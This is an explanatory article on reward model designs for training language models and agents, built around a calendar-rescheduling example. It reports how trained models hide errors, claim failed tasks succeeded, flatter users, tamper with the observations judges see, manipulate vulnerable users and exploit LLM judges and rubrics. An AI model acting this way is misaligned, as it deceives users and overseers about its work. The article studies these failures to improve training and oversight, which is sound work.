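# Judging outputs or judging outcomes: reward model designs compared

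## What a reward model scores and what it can see

In reinforcement learning, an AI system is trained on scores for its attempts at a task. A judge gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the models have learned to predict text. They also use it to train agents, which are language models that operate software on a user's behalf, for example by running commands, filling in forms and clicking through web pages.

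Most work, unlike a video game, has no built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of ordering food and answering email, where the goal exists only in the user's intentions. The paper proposes first learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the agent to maximise it. In the second stage, the agent learns what the user wants only through the reward model, so the result depends heavily on what that model scores and what evidence it has.

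### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is usually the whole reply. For an agent, the situation is everything it has done and observed so far, and the action might be a single click.

Training runs in a loop. The policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and an optimiser makes a small change to the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model that fix its behaviour. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the change as

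$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Ψ measures how good the action was, and the update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

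One common method sets Ψ to the score minus the average score of the other attempts at the same prompt. Three replies with scores of 5, 3 and 1 then get a Ψ of +3, 0 and −3, so training makes the first more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the third less likely. Only the judge's score enters the formula, so an undeserved 5 has the same effect as a deserved one. Many training runs also subtract a penalty when the policy moves far from a frozen copy of the starting model. This slows the drift toward whatever the judge overrates but doesn't correct the judge.

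### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A judge can be a person, a program, a language model with written grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to produce scores. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) first defines "reward model" broadly enough to include scores from fixed rules or software tools, but by default uses the term in the narrower sense of earlier literature, a learned judge. Developers train a judge because a training run can need scores for millions of replies, far more than people can read. People compare a sample of replies, and the reward model extends their preferences to the rest.

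The standard way to do this goes back to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item a hidden strength, r, and takes the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j to be

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

where σ, the logistic function, turns any difference in strength into a probability between 0 and 1.

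For language models, the reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs the score r. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the pairs of replies people compared.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's budget review from 15:00 to 16:00 in a calendar shared with three colleagues. A human rater compares the closing messages from two attempts. The first reads "Done! The review is now at 16:00 and everyone knows." The second reads "The calendar returned an error, and I could not confirm the change." The reward model currently scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first message with probability σ(1), about 0.73. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is 0.31, and fitting widens the gap a little. At a gap of 3, the predicted probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05.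 If the rater prefers the second message, the loss is 1.31, and fitting moves the scores in the opposite direction by a much larger amount.

The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same results as 1.5 and 0.5, so a raw reward of 1.5 has no meaning as a grade. The training pair consists of two texts and a preference, so if the rater couldn't see the calendar, the pair contains no information about whether the review actually moved.

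### From action to score

Between what an agent does and the number it gets for it lie several links:

action → world state → observation → belief → score

The agent submits a change to the calendar, which alters the world state. The world state is what is actually true, here the start time in the calendar's database and the notices in three inboxes. The judge receives some trace of that state as an observation, such as a log line, a screenshot or a message. It forms a belief about what happened from the observation, and that belief determines the score.

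Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the last links into mathematics. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the judge assigns to s after observing o. The judge's valuation is then the average of G over everything that might have happened, weighted by belief:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Suppose an assistant is asked to move a meeting, and the attempt is worth 1 if the meeting moves and 0 if it doesn't. A judge who reads the reply "Done!" and thinks it 90% likely to be true will score the attempt 0.9, whether or not the meeting moved. Much of the trouble with output grading starts with this gap between the score and the attempt's true value.

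Their analysis assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. They set aside the case in which the AI system itself tells people how its actions turned out. The calendar agent does this when it writes its closing message, so in practice actions often affect observations directly as well as through the state of the world.

A database query comes closer to the outcome than a message does, but it still returns a record, while the user wants three colleagues in a room at 16:00. Records can also lag behind events. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that read the system after each action and return true, false or unknown. They include "unknown" because updates in many large systems take time to show up, so a query made just after a change may still return the old value.

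No judge observes the outcome directly, so reward model designs differ in what the judge scores, what evidence it receives, and whether the policy can alter that evidence.

### Four designs and one meeting

Here is how four kinds of judge would handle the budget review.

| Design | What the judge scores | Evidence it receives | The policy's hold on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output grading | The closing message | The request and the message | Nearly total, since the policy writes the message |
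| Process supervision | Each step of the work | The record of steps, often with the agent's stated reasoning | Full over the reasoning; over the software's responses only if it can edit the record |
| Outcome verification | The event in the calendar store | The result of a query | It can write to the store, as the task requires |
| World-state estimate | Whether the attendees now have the new time | Screenshots and the attendees' replies | Strong over the screen, weak over what other people write |

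In output grading, the standard approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model fitted to human preferences scores the text or other artifact that the policy produces. The reward model doesn't need access to the systems the policy acts on, such as a user's calendar, so output grading is easy to apply to almost any task. But a true "Done!" and a false one are identical text, so without other evidence the reward model has to give them the same score.

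Process supervision scores the work as it goes along. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward as a sum over steps, in which each term depends on the request and on the steps so far:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

In the example, the steps might be finding the right event, checking three people's availability, changing the start time and sending the notices. Lambert describes the usual labels for reasoning steps as +1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect, and cautions that they grade the step, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. An agent may also do every step properly and still fail to move the review from 15:00 because the organiser has locked the event. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore gives each run two separate labels, a score for execution and a yes or no on whether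 a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Outcome verification checks the result instead of reading the text. In the same textbook's notation, the reward is 1 if the verifier returns "correct" and 0 otherwise. The result may be the answer to a mathematics problem or the output of a test suite; for the budget review, it is the start time in the calendar store. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, uses this kind of check to send an agent back to fix its work rather than to assign a reward. When the agent declares that it has finished, a separate checker receives only the user's instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's plan or its reasons for thinking the job is done. The checker has to find the calendar store itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. *Veritas* (2026), which generates such checkers automatically,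 gives them a similar rule. If comparing the database before and after can settle a requirement, the checker must follow the result of that comparison, regardless of what the dialogue says.

When the judge cannot query the store, or the store does not hold what matters, the judge has to rely on a world-state estimate, inferring what the action brought about from indirect evidence or a simulation. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a judge for agents that work through a graphical interface. The judge takes the instruction, selected screenshots from the run and a list of success conditions, and returns 1 or 0. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) notes that this kind of judge can see the desktop but not hidden files, configuration or an application's internal state. However, an estimate can cover things the database does not record. If two colleagues reply "see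 you at four" and a third does not reply, the judge learns something about the attendees that it could not get from the start time in the store, though it still has to guess about the third.

The word "outcome" in a reward model's name is a poor guide to the evidence the model uses, because the literature uses the term "outcome reward model" in different ways. Wu uses it for a model that scores an output as a whole, which is output grading. Lambert uses it for a network that learns to predict, at every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the final answer will be correct. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics* uses it for the judge of screenshots.

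The designs can also be combined. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) splits a verdict into separate claims and checks each against the final state and the record of the run before counting it. For the calendar agent, the claim "everyone knows" would earn no credit until the checker had found three notices in the outbox.

### Three ways to a high score and a bad result

Reward hacking is the broadest of the failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improvement on a measured objective through its omissions or artifacts, without improvement in the intended outcome. Omissions are hard to avoid because every judge gives the same score to many different courses of events. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to its account. Suppose the calendar check asks whether the store contains an event titled "Budget review" on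 Thursday at 16:00. An agent could create a new event with that title, invite nobody, and leave the original at 15:00. The query would return a match, and the agent would receive full reward for a failure, which is a false positive. If this shortcut takes less work than moving the real event, it will earn the reward more often, and training will favour it.

Sycophancy means pleasing or agreeing with a person at the expense of accuracy or of that person's own interest. Suppose the user had added, "Four o'clock suits everybody." The agent checks the calendars and finds that one colleague has a clash, but it moves the meeting anyway and replies that 16:00 is an excellent choice and works for the whole team. If the user is the one rating the message, she will probably rate it well. The sycophantic part is the agreement that everyone is free, not the friendly tone or the move itself, which she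 asked for. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a shift by the model toward a cue from the user, here her belief about everyone's availability, that compromises independent judgment or leaves out a correction that was due. By that definition, the reply would be sycophantic even if it said nothing false and only left out the clash. The query of the calendar store doesn't detect the problem, because the review is at 16:00, as the user asked.

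In sensor gaming, the policy changes the observations that reach the judge instead of the facts they are meant to show. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses "measurement tampering" for nearly the same thing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version called RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. It writes an observation as O(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ describes how the state shows up in the observation. Some change in Θ is normal, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

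The same problem can arise in the calendar example. The agent, unable to edit the locked event, opens the display settings and shifts the time zone by one hour. The review now appears on screen at 16:00. A judge that relies on the screenshot accepts this, but the store still holds the old time of 15:00, when three colleagues will turn up. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, S is unchanged and Θ has changed. Scrolling to another week also changes what the judge sees, but that falls within the intended range.

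Sensor gaming is a kind of reward hacking, and the two calendar tricks show why it deserves its own name. The agent that created a duplicate event left the evidence intact. The store did contain a budget review at 16:00, but a stricter query that looked up the original event and its guest list would catch the trick. A stricter check of the screenshot would not help in the other case, because the screenshot does not contain the correct time. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an exploitable reward function calls for a more accurate reward model, while interference with the reward process may call for stronger protection of the software, hardware and feedback behind it.

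## Grading the output: why looking good gets rewarded

Lang and colleagues analyzed what RLHF leads to when the judge can't tell a false "Done!" from a true one. They proved, under assumptions set out below, that if training settles on a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't, that policy gets the judge to overrate it, gives up real value to stop the judge from underrating it, or does both.

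### What RLHF learns from a judge who sees only part

In their model the policy observes the full state of the world, while the judge receives only observations. The judge values an attempt at V(o), the belief-weighted average from the previous section, and prefers the first of two attempts with probability

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[V(o) - V(o')]\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the judge's beliefs about the attempts. The number β sets how reliably the judge picks the attempt that looks better.

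Standard RLHF leaves the beliefs out. It fits the reward model as though the judge had watched the events themselves, so it credits the events with the value that the judge put on their traces. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges on the apparent return,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = V(O(s))$$

plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Here O(s) is the observation that the events s produce. Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs. The user wants the policy with the highest average true return, J.

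The two averages agree in one unrealistic case, where the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Such a judge could work out the policy's average return without looking at anything. Real raters don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it implicitly fits the same apparent return.

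### An install that may fail

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands. The judge reads the log. A successful install always prints a line, but the assistant can discard error messages by adding a few characters to its command. The simplified version below uses numbers chosen for illustration.

The install succeeds half the time, and a success is worth +10. A failure that shows in the log is worth −5, while a hidden failure is worth −9 because the user keeps using a broken machine without knowing it. When the log shows neither a success nor a failure, the judge assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1−q to the assistant never having tried, which is worth 0. The judge therefore scores such a log at −9q.

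| | Leave errors visible | Hide errors |
|---|---|---|
| True return | ½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 2.5 | ½ × 10 − ½ × 9 = 0.5 |
| Apparent return | 2.5 | ½ × 10 − ½ × 9q = 5 − 4.5q |

Hiding errors looks better when 5 − 4.5q is more than 2.5, or when q is below 5/9. A judge who is 20% suspicious (q = 0.2) gives the hiding policy an average of 4.1, although its true return is 0.5. Training on that judge's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors.

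The threshold does not depend on the success rate, because the two policies differ only when the install fails. It equals the harm of a visible failure divided by the harm of a hidden one. Lang and colleagues give the general form as 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm of concealment. If r is zero, hiding looks better to any judge who is not certain it is happening. A larger r lowers the threshold, but RLHF still protects a user who hates concealment only if she suspects it often enough. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated choices, the agents switched from hiding to honest logging at exactly the threshold given by the formula.

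Making the judge more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose the install succeeds only one time in ten. Trying it with errors visible then returns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so the assistant should do nothing, for a return of 0. But doing nothing produces a silent log, which a judge with q at 0.6 scores at −5.4. The judge's average score is −3.86 for trying the install and hiding any errors, and −3.5 for trying it with full logging. Because full logging scores highest, RLHF teaches the assistant to attempt an install that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding errors.

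### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

In the install example, the overestimation error is 9 − 9q when the assistant hides a failure. The underestimation error is 9q when the assistant never tried the install but the judge partly suspects it of hiding a failure. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over everything it might do.

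A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return. Hiding errors from the trusting judge fits this definition. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return, so the judge is better informed but the results are worse. The hopeless install with full logging is an example. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the policy to have any intent.

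Their theorem takes the truly best policy as the reference. Suppose that this policy isn't the best-looking one, and that the best-looking policy, the one RLHF selects, isn't truly best. Then the policy that RLHF selects must show at least one of the two failures. The reason fits in a few lines. By definition, apparent return equals true return plus overestimation minus underestimation, and the same holds for the averages:

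$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The selected policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the reference, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger than the reference's. This requires a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error combined with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error combined with the lower J is called overjustification.

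In the proof's idealised setting, each state always produces the same observation, the number of states is finite, and attempts have a fixed length. A single judge with fixed values makes unlimited comparisons, choosing according to the formula above. Lang and colleagues say that people don't choose this way, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem also doesn't quantify the damage. The errors alone don't show that a policy is bad, since in one of their examples the truly best policy looks better than it is.

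### When the developer knows what the judge believes

Standard RLHF fails partly because it models the judge incorrectly. A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could build them into the reward model and look for true values that explain the judge's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this can determine the true return in some cases but cannot in others.

But the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the outcomes the judge thinks possible. In the install example, suppose a judge who reads a line reporting success thinks it equally likely that error messages were on or off, and values success at 10 in both cases. A reward model that valued success at 0 with error messages on and at 20 with them off would have the same average and predict every choice equally well. Under that reward model, the hiding policy returns 5.5 and the honest one −2.5, so the assistant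 still learns to hide errors even though the developer has modelled the judge's beliefs perfectly.

In general, the feedback can't tell the true return G from any alternative

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where c is a constant and G′ averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation. (G′ must also be something that rewards for individual states could add up to.) Lang and colleagues call the set of such G′ the *ambiguity*. No amount of further comparison shrinks it. A learning algorithm can only choose among the candidates on other grounds, and some candidates lead to worse policies than plain RLHF does.

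Lang and colleagues tried belief-aware training on two toy problems, with two settings for each. The first was the install with hidden errors. In the second, a successful install leaves no message unless the assistant asks for long, tedious logs. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four cases. Belief-aware training found the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, where ambiguity remained, its policy still hid errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. The theory fully explains only the other two successes, both from the second problem, where the ambiguity vanishes.

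Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about a rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. A developer would still need a working model of what each rater believes on seeing each transcript. People don't hold beliefs about the whole state of anything as complicated as a real computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them.

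### From a robot hand to ordinary preference data

The best-known early case dates from 2017, when Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray of OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of short clips. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The evaluators' view had no depth, though nobody had hidden anything from them on purpose. This is an anecdote with no error rate, but it has all the parts of the theorem: a hidden state, an observation that made the result look better than it was, and an optimiser that found it.

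A judge can read a whole text reply and still not know the facts it refers to. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which replies people prefer, using the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies. They described each pair by 23 features and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of a reply being chosen while the others stay fixed. All else equal, people chose replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases somewhat more often, and they did the same for truthful replies. When the user is mistaken, these two preferences conflict, and a reward model fitted to such data has to trade one off against the other.

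*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that finding. It grades replies in three preference datasets, including the one from Anthropic, and accounts for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred replies are a little more validating on average, but ties are common, and the largest margins often occur where agreement is the right response. The pressure toward agreement varies with the topic, the user's openness and the instructions given to raters. Human preferences therefore reward flattery only in some cases, but optimisation is good at finding those cases.

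### Do people become worse judges?

A weakness in a reward model is a nuisance if people can still see that the outputs are bad, but a much bigger problem if training against the model also produces outputs that fool them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by having people evaluate a model's outputs from before and after training.

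The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest of a problem's tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage, and 10 computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests.

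| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain why they made more errors. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program for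 the same problem.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained on the true reward, which gave credit only for the correct option or for a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose far less. The question-answering model's explanations were mostly unconvincing because its reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

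In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the question-answering half. They went through the code and found that neither reward model ever received the passage. Each saw only the question, the options and the argument, so it could reward plausibility but could not check truth. The policy did receive passages, but the code cut them so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough to settle the question, as estimated by a language model that compared the cut and full versions. Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer policy model and full passages for both. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

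Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer set-up with the cut passages restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing information therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but not, by itself, why it got worse. They didn't repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward model. They also found milder truncation in about a third of the programming problems, but didn't run a corrected version of that task.

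According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information part of the design, since human judges often lack the full text too. That may be true, but a developer who noticed that the reward model wasn't given the passage would normally fix it, so the question-answering figures are poor evidence about a typical chatbot's training. The programming result is better evidence, because its weak reward was a deliberate and disclosed imitation of how people check code. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

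*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's replies, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the same training made all four kinds of misleading language it tracks more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to leave a false impression).

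### Training on users' approval

A thumbs-up from a user is free for the developer, but users, unlike paid raters, have no instructions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated training on this feedback. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training reinforced the conversations that users liked best and discouraged those they liked least, and the updated model then generated conversations for the next round.

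One of the four settings closely resembles the install example. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had gone through, carried on as if it had never tried, or discouraged the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The last tactic is the subtlest because it involves no false statement about the booking. In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft in users who wanted encouragement, to leave out the dangers when a user was wavering, and to agree with political opinions however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

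Not every user would reward such behavior, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-style conversations with a mix of users. Background details suggested whether a user was gullible and dependent or able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. Auditors who sampled conversations at random would mostly see proper advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

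Neither of two obvious remedies worked reliably. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations before training worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

All of this feedback was simulated, and some of it was designed to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues call the setting with wavering users unrealistic, because those users had a good experience whenever they took the harmful action. The study shows that a model can learn to find such users with a modest amount of training, but not how common they are. OpenAI's rollback of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that training on real users' approval can have similar effects. The booking problem can arise with ordinary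 users, because anyone who can't see the tool's response lacks the same information as the judge with the incomplete log. Users will often rate the conversation before they get to the airport, and hindsight feedback is meant to address this delay.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers often use a language model as the grader. In their survey, Wang and colleagues point out that this shifts the gap between the score and what people want, because the policy now optimises toward another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and preferences in wording. Some of these blind spots are crude. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) found that judges given a reference answer accepted replies containing no answer up to 80% of the time, and that retraining a judge on such replies made it much more robust.

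A flaw in the judge does no damage until the policy produces an answer that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied two numbers that a developer can measure before training: how often the policy produces a given kind of empty answer, and how often the judge accepts it. The product is how often the flaw will earn reward at the start of training. Suppose the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time but the policy produces it once in a thousand replies, and the judge accepts another kind 60% of the time but the policy produces it four times in a thousand. The first earns 0.9 rewards per thousand replies and the second earns 2.4, so the policy should start exploiting the second kind sooner. In their main experiment, the policy exploited a flaw in 12 training runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest product in all 12 runs, and the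 one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When genuine attempts at a prompt keep failing, an undeserved reward is furthest above the average and produces the largest update. Reassuringly, the small policy in these experiments almost never produced empty answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues had to plant examples in its earlier training, and control runs without them showed no exploitation.

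More capable models may find ways to game a reward by reasoning about their score, rather than by chance. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a task in which a high score required editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it was shown its low score and asked to reflect and try again, it did so in 2% of sequences of attempts, and the other models tested did so in up to 97%. These results involved no training.

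Another model can also check transcripts for hacks afterwards. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found in *RH-Detect* that the best of six off-the-shelf models told hacked from clean transcripts with more than 93% accuracy. The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts in which a model used tools, where a judge most needs help.

### Rubrics: smaller questions, the same judge

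Much recent training replaces the single overall grade with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. For a question about a medicine, the criteria might be that the answer names a dangerous interaction, states the maximum dose and advises seeing a doctor if symptoms persist. A language model marks each criterion as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

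$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.7. This method is appealing because a developer can see which criteria produced the score. A grader should also make fewer mistakes on a narrow question than on "how good is this?"

Rubrics mostly change how a policy can earn undeserved reward. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but be bad in ways they don't mention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Three frontier models from different companies, which weren't used in training, regraded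 the answers.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured how often all three outside models rejected the credit. Under the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent new gains were judging errors. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of error. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, read in a claim that the answer never made, or settled for the right general topic. Better judging greatly reduces these errors but costs more per grade.

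A strong judge does much less about gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

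The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it left out something it shouldn't contain. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but it is nearly impossible to list every way an answer might be padded, irrelevant or subtly false. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. They ran each configuration once, and their reference panel consists of models that may share errors with the judges being tested. However, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

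Developers have begun to treat the two weaknesses separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can identify when a policy starts to exploit them and test whether a monitoring agent can detect this from the training logs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy's target keeps changing. It also tracks how many criteria the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects, and cautions that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. A repaired rubric can include a criterion for whether an answer's claims are true, but the judge must then determine whether they are, often with only the answer to go by.

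## Grading the steps: process supervision

Grading only the final answer to a problem may reveal that the answer is wrong without showing where the work went wrong. Supporters of process supervision hope that scoring each step makes errors easier to find and teaches the policy to reach correct answers through sound reasoning.

A process reward model is a neural network that does this scoring. It reads a problem and the steps so far, and outputs r, the probability that the latest step is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training loss for a solution with n labelled steps:

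$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

Here y is 1 if a step is labeled "correct" and 0 if it is labeled "incorrect". A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss on a step labeled correct and 2.30 on a step labeled incorrect. What the model learns therefore depends on where the labels come from.

### Labels from people and labels from sampling

Two early projects paid people to label solutions to maths problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something false or had to be undone for the solution to succeed. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect.

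In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to mark each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the project to stop at the first negative step. The labellers knew the right answer but didn't see a reference solution, because it might have biased them toward one route. Most of the solutions they saw were wrong ones that the current reward model rated highly, chosen because each had to contain at least one step that the model had misjudged. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

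Developers can also estimate the labels by sampling. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes cutting a solution off after some step, having a model finish it several times, and counting how many attempts reach the known answer. If three of eight attempts do, a "hard" label marks the step correct because at least one succeeded, while a "soft" label gives it 3/8, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. A binary search can find the first error in a 16-step solution with four of these tests instead of sixteen. It starts from step 8. If any attempt succeeds from there, the first error must come later, and if none does, it must come at step 8 or before.

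Human labels measure whether a step is correct, while sampled labels measure the chance that it leads to the right answer. Liu and colleagues distinguish this chance, which they call the step's value, from its correctness. A false step can have a high value if the model finishing the solution tends to repair the mistake, and a valid step can have a low value if it leads into a calculation the model can't complete.

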